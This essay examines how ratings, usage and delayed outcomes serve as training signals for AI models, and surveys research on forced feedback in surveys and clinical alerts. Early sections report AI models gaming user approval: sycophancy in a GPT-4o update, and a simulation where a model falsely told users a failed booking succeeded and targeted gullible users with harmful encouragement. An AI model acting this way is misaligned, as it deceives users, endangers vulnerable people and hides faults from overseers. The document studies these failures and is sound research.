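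A small example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3*w*  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds one-third. If a developer separately tested two changes that each raised *w* from 0 to 0.2, the frank answer would still score higher in both tests. Together the changes would raise *w* to 0.4, and training would begin to favour flattery.

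OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company went with the favourable figures over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

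The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In this case, ratings and behaviour agreed, but the testers disagreed with both. The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to create the reward. Cursor's test of Composer may have had the same weakness.

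OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would improve its A/B tests and announce small updates along with their known limitations, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

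The thumbs data's contribution to the fault has not been measured. The update included several changes at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Separating the effects of just three changes and their combinations would require training and testing eight versions of the model, and OpenAI has reported no such comparison. The case is good evidence that favourable ratings and usage can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on ratings caused it.

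### Approval of flattering and manipulative answers

Researchers had already shown in simulations how training on approval could go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book a flight but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

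In another test, the model talked to simulated users about personal problems such as drug use. Some of them, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would have seen mostly good answers.

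Williams and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are. Since then, the GPT-4o update has shown that real users can approve of a sycophantic model, and the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that some people approve of conversations with Claude that could distort their judgement. Neither case shows a released model learning to single out susceptible people.

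*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people read or took part in chatbot conversations about a conflict with someone else. Those who got sycophantic answers rated them as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the study with hypothetical chats and 10% in the one with live chats. If people act as they said they would, a developer would see better ratings and more return visits, but no sign of the conflicts users had left unresolved.

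Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for effects over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

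That difference is small, and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. It is still informative because it would not have shown up in the ratings, which favoured the sycophantic chatbot, or in simple behavioural data, since the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to than to say that it was objective.

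More flattery doesn't always bring better ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of one model. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. They measured how often each version ended with the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

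| Version | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective version | Respectfulness, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

People were less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others, but they were no more satisfied with the sycophantic versions than with the default, which was already quite sycophantic. A developer also could not have told from the ratings that the strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

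The participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy test, so they weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The difference matters to a developer because a cold manner is easier to fix than people's dislike of being contradicted. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 other people revise emails with advice from one of the versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so an assistant that people like less isn't necessarily more useful.

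### When better help gets a worse rating

In a Microsoft Research experiment, the less popular assistant produced better work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with help from a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working.

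For the first brief, about half the participants used an assistant that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide the work, and offered options suited to their request. The others used an ordinary chatbot beside a document. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot for the second brief.

A language model calibrated against human ratings scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. First briefs written with the planning assistant scored an average of 0.09 points (nearly 0.3 standard deviations) higher than those written with the ordinary chatbot. Human raters who scored a sample of the briefs found a larger difference of 0.44 points, although they saw the original formatting, which the language model was not given. Yet users rated the planning assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control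 and found the work more demanding. A developer who chose between the assistants by user ratings would have kept the ordinary chatbot.

Those ratings may have been a fair response to the extra work. People with the planning assistant took about 28 minutes to write the first brief, compared with about 16 for the others, and a slightly better brief may not always be worth the extra time. But people gave the ratings before some of the benefits appeared. On the second brief, those who had used the planning assistant spent no more time than the others, found the work no harder and scored 0.07 points higher. They also gave the chatbot clearer instructions.

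Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked participants what they had written about. Among the 159 who replied, 65% of those who had used the planning assistant remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. Nearly half of the participants didn't reply and the estimates are imprecise, so the evidence for better memory is weaker than the evidence for better writing. Remembering a topic also doesn't show that participants understood it.

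People often misjudge this kind of help because effort is easier to notice as it happens than learning or lost time. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less, and a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

### The case for relying on behaviour

Behavioural data comes from nearly everyone who uses a product, including the many who never rate anything. People also spend their own time when they act, whereas what they say may reflect who they would like to be. Zhao and colleagues quote an argument from Netflix engineers that a ranking based only on predicted ratings could leave out things people would want to watch but might not rate highly. For example, someone may give a documentary five stars and still want a comedy after work.

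Behaviour is the strongest guide when the user's action is close to their goal and they can judge the result immediately. It suits decisions such as how to order search results, when to show code suggestions and which of two layouts helps people finish a form. Developers can often improve the signal by waiting a little before measuring it, as Cursor does when it checks whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

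Behaviour is a poor guide to what belongs in a news feed, because people stop to look at things that anger them. It is also risky as a reward when the system can change the behaviour without helping anyone, as Composer did by asking needless questions. More use of a product can mean that it is useful, that it is hard to put down, or that people are struggling to find what they need.

### The case for relying on stated judgements

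Only the user knows whether an answer addressed what they had in mind, or whether they are tired of a subject they keep clicking on. A direct judgement lets them say so and gives them some control over a system that would otherwise learn from their habits, including ones they are trying to break.

Overriding people's judgements for their own good also raises a moral problem, because the developer may simply be replacing their values with the company's. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that users who approve of answers that take over a decision may really want to defer to someone else, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. People sensibly defer to doctors and accountants. A developer should overrule a high rating only with evidence that the answer was false or led to harm, not just because they believe users should have wanted something different.

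Explicit feedback is most useful for decisions about tone, format, relevance and what a person wants to see less of. It also suits personal settings, where a mistaken preference mostly affects the person who expressed it. It is a weak guide when users can't check the facts, when an answer flatters them, or when help requires effort from them. For factual accuracy, a developer should rely on tests with known answers or on expert reviewers rather than on ratings or behaviour.

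### The case for delayed outcomes

A delayed outcome is something the developer measures after the help has had time to work or fail, such as an exam result, a bug found a month later or a person's view of a decision once they have lived with it. It comes closest to measuring what serves users. Some people in the Claude data sent personal messages that the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when they received the draft would have come too early to reflect that regret.

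However, the delay has to be long enough. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to encourage them. Taking the rating slightly later made the problem worse, because users were then enjoying the experience and had not yet been harmed by it.

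Delayed outcomes are also expensive to measure. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, in standard deviations, a simple comparison of two versions needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people per version, or about 400 in this case, all of whom have to stay in the study for weeks. Following people for that long also means collecting more information about their lives, which calls for their consent. Someone still has to decide which outcome matters, and that is partly a question of values. A tutoring company might measure exam marks when its students care more about enjoying the subject.

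For these reasons, delayed outcomes are a poor basis for adjusting a model several times a day. They work best for deciding whether to release a major change and whether to keep using a quicker signal as a reward. Checking them matters most in education, health, personal advice and finance, where a bad answer can seem helpful for a long time.

A developer can make both decisions with one long A/B test that compares the old and new versions after several weeks on an outcome not used in training. Repeating the test over several releases shows whether versions with better ratings or more use also tend to have better outcomes. If they do, the developer has some grounds for training on the quicker signal between experiments. If a coding assistant's accepted edits keep rising but so do the bugs found a month later, the developer should give acceptance less weight, even if programmers are pleased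 with the assistant.

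## What do people do when they are made or pushed to give feedback?

Developers need enough ratings before they can compare them with later outcomes, and most users leave none. An obvious way to get more ratings is to block users' work until they leave one.

Suppose a coding assistant won't accept another request until the programmer rates its last answer from one to five stars. She might reread the answer and rate it honestly, or carelessly click whichever star is nearest to her cursor. She might give one star to an answer she thought was good because having to rate it annoyed her, or she might close the assistant and write the code herself.

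If a user leaves rather than give a required star rating, the log records an abandoned session. If she does give one, the developer can't tell from it whether she was honest, hurried or annoyed.

### Reactance and satisficing

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm described it in 1966. *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (Décieux, Mergener and colleagues, 2015) applies it to questionnaires that don't let people skip questions. People who feel pressured may find the option they have lost more attractive than those they still have. Someone who can't skip a question about their sex life may regain control by quitting the survey, or may stay and give a false answer.

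People can resent losing the option to skip a question only if they notice they have lost it. Someone who answers every question anyway may never find out that skipping was impossible, and someone who expects forms to be compulsory may not mind. A company would therefore probably annoy its users more by making a long-optional rating compulsory than by requiring it from the start.

Satisficing means settling for an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one, and people can do it without being annoyed. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires. In his account, a careful respondent has to understand the question, search their memory, combine what they remember into a judgement and fit that judgement to the available options. A person who is satisficing rushes these steps, or skips the second and third and picks an option that looks reasonable.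 People do this more when a question is difficult, when they find that kind of thinking hard, and when they don't care about the result.

In *Response quality in nonprobability and probability based online panels*, Cornesse and Blom (2020) looked for three signs of satisficing: giving the same answer to every item in a list, choosing the midpoint of a scale and leaving questions blank. Requiring feedback prevents only the blanks, which are the easiest of the three to recognise, since a three-star rating may be somebody's considered opinion.

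Reactance can lead to satisficing, since an annoyed person has less reason to think carefully, but the two need different remedies. A shorter form takes less effort, but people still have to fill it in. A "prefer not to answer" button lets them decline, but it also lets them skip questions they could have answered with a little thought.

### Experiments with forced answers

Most online survey software lets researchers make every question compulsory. In *Forced-response in online surveys*, Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007) ran a questionnaire on the University of Vienna's student server. According to Décieux and colleagues, 64.1% of people dropped out of the version with compulsory questions, compared with 18.6% for the version without them. Compulsory questions also changed who was left, because men and women dropped out at different rates when they could skip questions, but not when they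 had to answer.

This was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not fully control who got which version, as they would have in a randomised experiment. Later randomised experiments have found much smaller effects.

Décieux and colleagues emailed about 20,000 students at two German universities, and 625 made up the final sample. The questionnaire had about 100 items on relationships and sexuality. After the opening pages, the software randomly assigned each student to one of three versions with different rules about skipping questions, which nobody knew in advance. The first version let students skip any question. The second showed an error page asking for an answer if they left a question blank. The third also required an answer to every question, but always included an option such as "I don't want to answer".

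| | Free to skip | Compulsory | Compulsory, with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted a dishonest answer | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Average number of questions unanswered | 1.28 | 0 | 1.71 |

The differences in dropout and in attention-check results (on items such as "please click 'partially agree'") were not statistically significant. Making questions compulsory also gained the researchers very little, because students who were free to skip left only about one question in a hundred blank.

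Décieux and colleagues nevertheless concluded that forcing people to answer makes them leave. They pointed to the 80 students in the compulsory version who tried to skip a question and saw the error page. Of these, 35% dropped out, compared with 9% of the students who never encountered compulsion. But students who try to skip questions may be more likely to quit even when they aren't forced to answer.

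The published percentages suggest that this is what happened. They imply that 29 students left the compulsory version, 28 of whom had tried to skip a question. In the version that allowed skipping, about 79 students skipped a question and about 30 left. If nearly all of those 30 had also skipped one, then skippers quit at about the same rate with or without the error page. The comparison between the randomised groups, 13.7% and 14.1%, is more reliable.

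The students with an option to decline were the least likely to admit that they had answered dishonestly. Students who were free to skip admitted it more often, perhaps because nobody had told them that they could skip and they still felt pressure to answer. However, the question about honesty came at the end, so students who had already left never saw it, and those who did may have lied about having lied.

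#### Telling people the rule in advance

A second experiment dealt with several of these problems. *Forced answering in online surveys* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2016) analysed 812 unpaid students from two German universities who answered 70 questions on the same topic. This time the instructions told one randomly chosen group that they had to answer each question to reach the next page, and told the other that they could skip any question. A button let people quit at any point and took them to the closing questions, so the researchers could also ask some of those who left how they had felt.

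Those closing questions measured reactance with four statements, such as "The questionnaire made me angry", which students rated from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.78, so most students were not very angry. Requiring answers raised the average by about 0.11 points.

Overall, 12.8% of the students dropped out, and the correlation between having to answer and dropping out was 0.09. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 10% of those who could skip questions dropped out, compared with 16% of those who couldn't. The difference is statistically significant and would matter to anyone running a survey, but it is much smaller than the gap in Vienna.

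About a quarter of the students admitted giving at least one dishonest answer. Having to answer, rather than being allowed to skip, made no measurable difference to honesty (correlation −0.01).

Sischka and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied the effect of compulsion on reactance by the association between reactance and the outcome:

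| Outcome | Compulsion → reactance | Reactance → outcome | Estimated path through reactance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Dishonest answers | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.09 |

The last three columns show changes in log odds. The path to dropping out corresponds to about 15% higher odds, and the path to dishonesty to about 3%. The evidence that compulsion leads people to lie by annoying them is weak, because the interval for dishonesty extends to zero and a conventional test of that path gave a *p*-value of 0.15.

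The evidence on dropout is stronger but still doesn't prove that anger made people leave. The experiment randomised the rule but not the students' anger, which they reported only after they had finished or quit. Those who had just quit may have exaggerated how irritating the questionnaire was to justify leaving.

Written answers did get worse when students had to respond. In *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, Décieux, Mergener and colleagues analysed 914 students, apparently a larger sample from the same experiment. On an open-ended question, 3.6% of the answers from students who had to respond were meaningless, compared with 0.8% from those who could skip. The compulsory answers were also shorter, averaging 54 characters against 74, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. At any given point in the survey, students who had to answer were about 47%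 more likely to leave, although the confidence interval runs from 2% to 111%.

Making a question compulsory can shorten the average answer even if willing respondents write as much as before, because people who would have left it blank add only a word or two. To check whether willing respondents also wrote less, a developer could compare the longest answers from the compulsory and optional groups, since reluctant respondents are unlikely to have written them.

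*The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020), the journal article on this research, reported the same pattern of more reactance, more dropout and shorter open-ended answers.

#### Why some studies found no effect

Several experiments in marketing research found no increase in dropout when questions were compulsory. Albaum, Roster and colleagues (2010), in *Designing web surveys in marketing research*, tested compulsory questions on a general American sample and found no evidence that they reduced the share of people who finished. People had little to hide because the topics were innocuous, but that can't fully explain the result, since a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in the United States and Hong Kong, included a sensitive topic and again found no effect.

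Décieux and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in who took part. The marketing studies used survey panels, whose members will put up with more because they earn points or other rewards for finishing. The German students received no reward and could quit without losing anything.

Albaum and colleagues found no difference in the content of the answers between the two groups, so panel members didn't necessarily answer carelessly instead. For easy, harmless questions, most people may find it simplest to answer truthfully even when they have to answer.

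### Reasons for dismissing clinical alerts

Many workers must answer questions throughout the day, not just in a single survey. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the drug could interact with another or that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors can usually override the warning, but some hospitals require them to give a reason.

Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, studied 291,890 overrides at US veterans' hospitals. According to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a summary from a US health agency, doctors had to type a reason when they overrode a critical warning but usually not for a lesser one. Still, the researchers classified 53% of the responses to critical warnings as "no reason provided". They judged only 20% of all responses useful to the pharmacist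 who checked the order next, which is a little over 40% of the responses that contained a reason.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Software at two hospitals in Riyadh issued 4.4 million drug alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, and doctors overrode 95% of them. To override an alert, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, and the software then prompted them to type an explanation.

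The menu entry "no overridden reason selected" accounted for 37.7% of the alert overrides. Another 43.4% had "physician approved override", which explains little about why the physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed something in only 13,461 cases (0.3%), and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

This is partly because there were so many alerts that a doctor who explained each one properly would have had little time for anything else. For inpatients, the software generated more than three alerts for every medication order. Four-fifths of all alerts warned about duplicate drugs. Prescribing an unusual dose by combining tablets of different strengths could set off several alerts.

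Doctors who gave empty reasons had usually made sound decisions anyway. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts, spread across the different types, and judged that the doctor had been right to override 79% of them. But for warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, they agreed with only 16 of 37 overrides. A developer reading the log would see much the same menu choices either way, so the required reasons wouldn't help them tell sensible overrides from dangerous ones.

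Menus can also hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users who overrode it had to pick a reason from a list, and the most common choice, in 283 of 1,243 alerts, was that they would repeat the measurement. That may have been true, but it was also an easy way to dismiss the alert without criticising it. In the 98 typed comments, some users disagreed with the recommendation and others complained that the alert disrupted their work.

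#### What irritated comments revealed

Some of the comments that clinicians typed when they overrode alerts turned out to be valuable. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group that had drawn at least ten comments each. The researchers read up to 50 comments on each rule and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement, which together made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

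One rule was supposed to recommend beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking one. Clinicians replied "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The software had classified carvedilol, which the patients were taking, as an "alpha/beta blocker", and the rule didn't include that category. Another rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the hospital fixed that rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

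The number of comments did not help the researchers find faulty rules. When they ranked the rules by how often people commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. When they ranked them by the share of comments with signs of irritation, such as certain words or strings of exclamation marks, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17.

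These comments show that people who are annoyed with a system sometimes know exactly what is wrong with it, so a team that discards bad-tempered remarks may lose its best bug reports. They don't show that making people explain themselves produces good evidence, because most alerts had no comments, which suggests that commenting was optional.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compared comments on overrides with purely voluntary feedback. Two American hospital groups put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, and clicking one opened a page for comments. From January 2019 to June 2022, the hospitals displayed about 47 million alerts and received 623,270 comments on overrides, but only 2,639 through the faces, about one for every 18,000 alerts.

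Although there were few voluntary comments, Rubins and colleagues found them better for deciding what to change, because the link was clearly labelled as feedback. Clinicians used the override box for many other things. Some wrote notes to colleagues, such as "please discuss with patient", who never received them. Some typed their passwords, apparently because they mistook it for a password field, and the hospitals had to add a filter to remove them.

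The voluntary channel was also fast. At one hospital, an alert meant for a few surgical patients went live with a test setting that displayed it for every adult. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours, after the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient visits. But comments in the override box also revealed faults. One comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led the team to discover that another alert's rule omitted carvedilol, and correcting the rule cut that alert's frequency by 97%.

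When a user clicked a frown on an alert without leaving a comment, the people reading the feedback couldn't use it, because they couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole records system. A product that required users to click a face on every alert would have collected millions of such clicks.

### Corrections and trust

Asking for feedback can also change what people think of the system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with software that appeared to find human faces in photographs. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes around the faces, so they controlled every mistake.

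They recruited crowd workers online and analysed results from 153. Each person reviewed three sets of 30 pictures. About half had to correct every error, by deleting boxes that didn't contain a face and drawing new ones around faces the system had missed. This group was told that the system would learn from these corrections, and waited 45 seconds between sets while it supposedly did so. The others only had to mark each result as right or wrong, and understood that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

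Everyone saw 18 faulty pictures out of 90. For some people the system improved from 70% accuracy in the first set to 90% in the last, for others it got worse by the same amount, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system trusted it less than people who didn't, by about 0.45 standard deviations, whether or not it improved. Those who made corrections also estimated that the system was less accurate, although both groups had seen the same number of errors. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. Earlier research on human teams had found that people trust a leader who considers their suggestions and lose trust in one who ignores them.

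The researchers think that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Agreeing with the system takes one click, but disagreeing requires finding the missing face and drawing a box around it. By the end, people may remember the mistakes better than the successes. The extra work may also have annoyed them.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the groups differed in effort, in the delays and in what they expected the system to do with their answers. Both groups also had to judge every picture, so the experiment compares two kinds of required feedback, one more demanding than the other. It doesn't show that asking for a quick rating would lower trust, and Honeycutt and colleagues say that optional feedback might have a different effect.

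Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results, even slightly. Having that option gives people control over the system, but requiring them to correct it makes more work for them.

Lower trust can be reasonable, since people who rely on a system that is wrong one time in five should remember that it makes mistakes. The problem for a developer is that the request for feedback lowered trust, not a change in the system's quality. Users who have just spent ten minutes correcting a product may rate it lower in a company's survey than otherwise similar users who haven't.

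### Retaliation, inflation and payment

People can also feel pressure when nothing blocks their work, because a rating may have consequences for them or for someone else. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and each could see the other's rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) found that this reciprocity distorted the ratings. Buyers who complained could expect a complaint in return, so they had reason to stay silent or rate a purchase more kindly than it deserved. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

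People can inflate ratings out of kindness as well as fear. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) examined online marketplaces in which a low score can keep a worker from getting future jobs. Raters didn't want to harm workers, so they gave higher scores than they otherwise would have. This raised the average, which made an ordinary score look bad and put more pressure on the next rater. Over time the scores became less useful for telling good workers from poor ones.

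A chatbot can't retaliate against a user or lose income over a bad rating, so these pressures should be weaker in AI products. They may return when a person is involved as well as the software. A customer who dealt with both a chatbot and a human agent may give five stars to protect the agent. An employee may hesitate to criticise a tool that their manager chose if the manager can see who said what. But some people still criticise software when they can be identified. The hospitals in Rubins and colleagues' study emailed each comment to the alert team with the clinician's name, and most of the faces that clinicians clicked were still frowns.

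Payment is a gentler form of pressure, and its effect on the answers depends partly on who it persuades to respond. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2023) analysed an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a place that had no reviews yet. The offer brought in more reviews, and these were more negative on average than the ones guests wrote without an incentive.

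This suggests that the unpaid reviews missed some disappointed guests, and that a reward could recover their opinions. LaunchCast listeners left a similar gap by seldom rating songs they felt neutral about. But guests got the coupon for writing a review, whatever it said, and a review requires at least a few sentences. Paying for a single tap would give people less reason to think. Although the paid reviews gave better information, they didn't clearly benefit hosts or Airbnb, with no measurable effect on nights sold or revenue.

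### How far the results apply to AI products

None of these experiments randomly assigned users of a working AI product to required ratings, optional ratings or no ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues came closest, but their system was a simulation and everyone had to respond. We therefore have to infer the likely effects of required ratings in a chatbot or coding assistant from surveys and hospital alerts, which resemble such products in different ways.

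The German surveys asked about sex and relationships, so people had a privacy motive for lying or leaving. Rating a piece of code reveals almost nothing about the programmer, which removes that motive. Asking someone to explain what was wrong with a chatbot's advice about an illness or a marriage would be more like the surveys, because the answer could reveal private information.

Leaving is also harder in the middle of a task. The students lost nothing by closing the questionnaire, but a programmer who abandons a coding assistant has to do the work some other way. People who need the product to finish their work would probably stay, as the paid panel members did. A low dropout rate after a company starts requiring ratings would then show that users depend on the product, not that they are happy to answer. More users might leave if they could easily switch to a competing chatbot.

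Hospital alerts are a better guide to what happens when people are asked the same question many times a day. Suppose a person receives 30 answers a day from a chatbot, and that judging each answer takes 20 seconds while tapping a star takes one second. Tapping without judging would save nine and a half minutes a day. Even someone who started out conscientious would have reason to stop judging the answers, and could form the habit without feeling any resentment.

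However, the share of meaningless entries in Riyadh can't be used to predict the share of careless star ratings. The doctors had to use a menu and a text box, and each prompt came after they had already made a decision. Stars take less effort, so a larger share of people might answer honestly. But careless ratings are harder to detect than entries like "Gjgfh", because a careless four stars looks the same as an honest one.

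A user who has to choose between two chatbot answers before continuing may simply pick the one on the left, the shorter one or the one that finished loading first. These choices are systematic, so they would add position bias or a preference for brevity to the data, and a reward model could learn these biases.

A company could measure these effects by requiring ratings from a random group of users and leaving them optional for another. It would need to compare how many people abandon their sessions, how long they take to rate and how often their ratings agree with an independent check, such as whether the code passes its tests. The group required to rate would include many people who normally give no feedback, so its average rating might well be closer to what users as a whole think. But if its ratings agreed with the tests much less often than the optional group's did, the company would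 have collected ratings from those people without learning what they think.

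## How do careless or resentful answers affect a model, and can they be detected?

Suppose a chatbot makes its users choose between answers A and B before they can continue. A share *c* of them answer carelessly and pick A with probability *d*. The others pay attention and prefer A with probability *p*. The share of all choices that go to A is then

*q* = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cd*.

People who click at random pick A half the time, so *d* is 0.5 and the formula becomes

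*q* − 0.5 = (1 − *c*)(*p* − 0.5).

Random clicks therefore shrink A's lead or deficit but don't change which answer wins in the long run. If 60% of attentive users prefer A and 40% of users click at random, A gets 56% of the choices.

The smaller margin is harder to tell apart from chance. Random variation in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a margin that is 1 − *c* times as large takes about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many answers. In this example, where 40% of users click at random, the developer would need about 280 answers to be as confident that A is better as they would be with 100 attentive answers.

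More answers can't fully correct a reward model, however. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the scores of answers A and B is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that a user picks A. If 95% of attentive users prefer A, the difference should be 2.9. With 40% of users clicking at random, A wins only 77% of the time and the difference falls to 1.2. Even if no attentive user chose B, A would win only 80% of the time, and the difference would be 1.4. The reward model would still put the answers in the right order, but it would underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a good one. This matters if the developer adds the reward model's score to others, such as a score for safety.

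Careless users do more damage when they all tend to click the same thing. Suppose only 40% of attentive users prefer A, but A is the default choice, and the 30% of users who are careless pick it nine times out of ten. A's share is then

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55,

so the less popular answer wins. With these preferences and this default, the result reverses once more than (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 20%, of users are careless. Collecting more answers only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

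Resentful users may pick the worse answer on purpose. If a share *h* of users do this, the better answer's expected margin over the worse one is multiplied by 1 − 2*h*, so 20% of users answering out of spite reduce it as much as 40% clicking at random.

Annoyed users can also distort thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose users would approve of 80% of answers from either of two versions of a chatbot, but 10% of users give a thumbs-down whatever the answer because they resent being asked for a rating. Both versions then score 72%. If one version asks more often and annoys 20% of its users, its score falls to 64%, although its answers are just as good.

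### Large required samples and small careful ones

The main argument for requiring ratings is that it removes selection bias, because everyone has to answer. The example with the default choice shows what this can cost. The true figure is 40%, but 10,000 required answers put it at about 55%, an error of 0.15. Now suppose the developer instead gets attentive answers from 200 users chosen at random. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

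√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

The estimate will usually fall between 33% and 47% and will favour the wrong answer only about once in 500 attempts. By average squared error, the 10,000 required answers give an estimate about as accurate as 11 attentive answers from a random sample would.

Most developers don't have a random sample, though. They have ratings from volunteers. The earlier formula for the share of positive ratings applies to them too, with A's supporters in place of satisfied users. When 40% of users really prefer A, it gives:

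| How much likelier A's supporters are to answer | A's share among volunteers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1.83 times | 55% | 0.15 |
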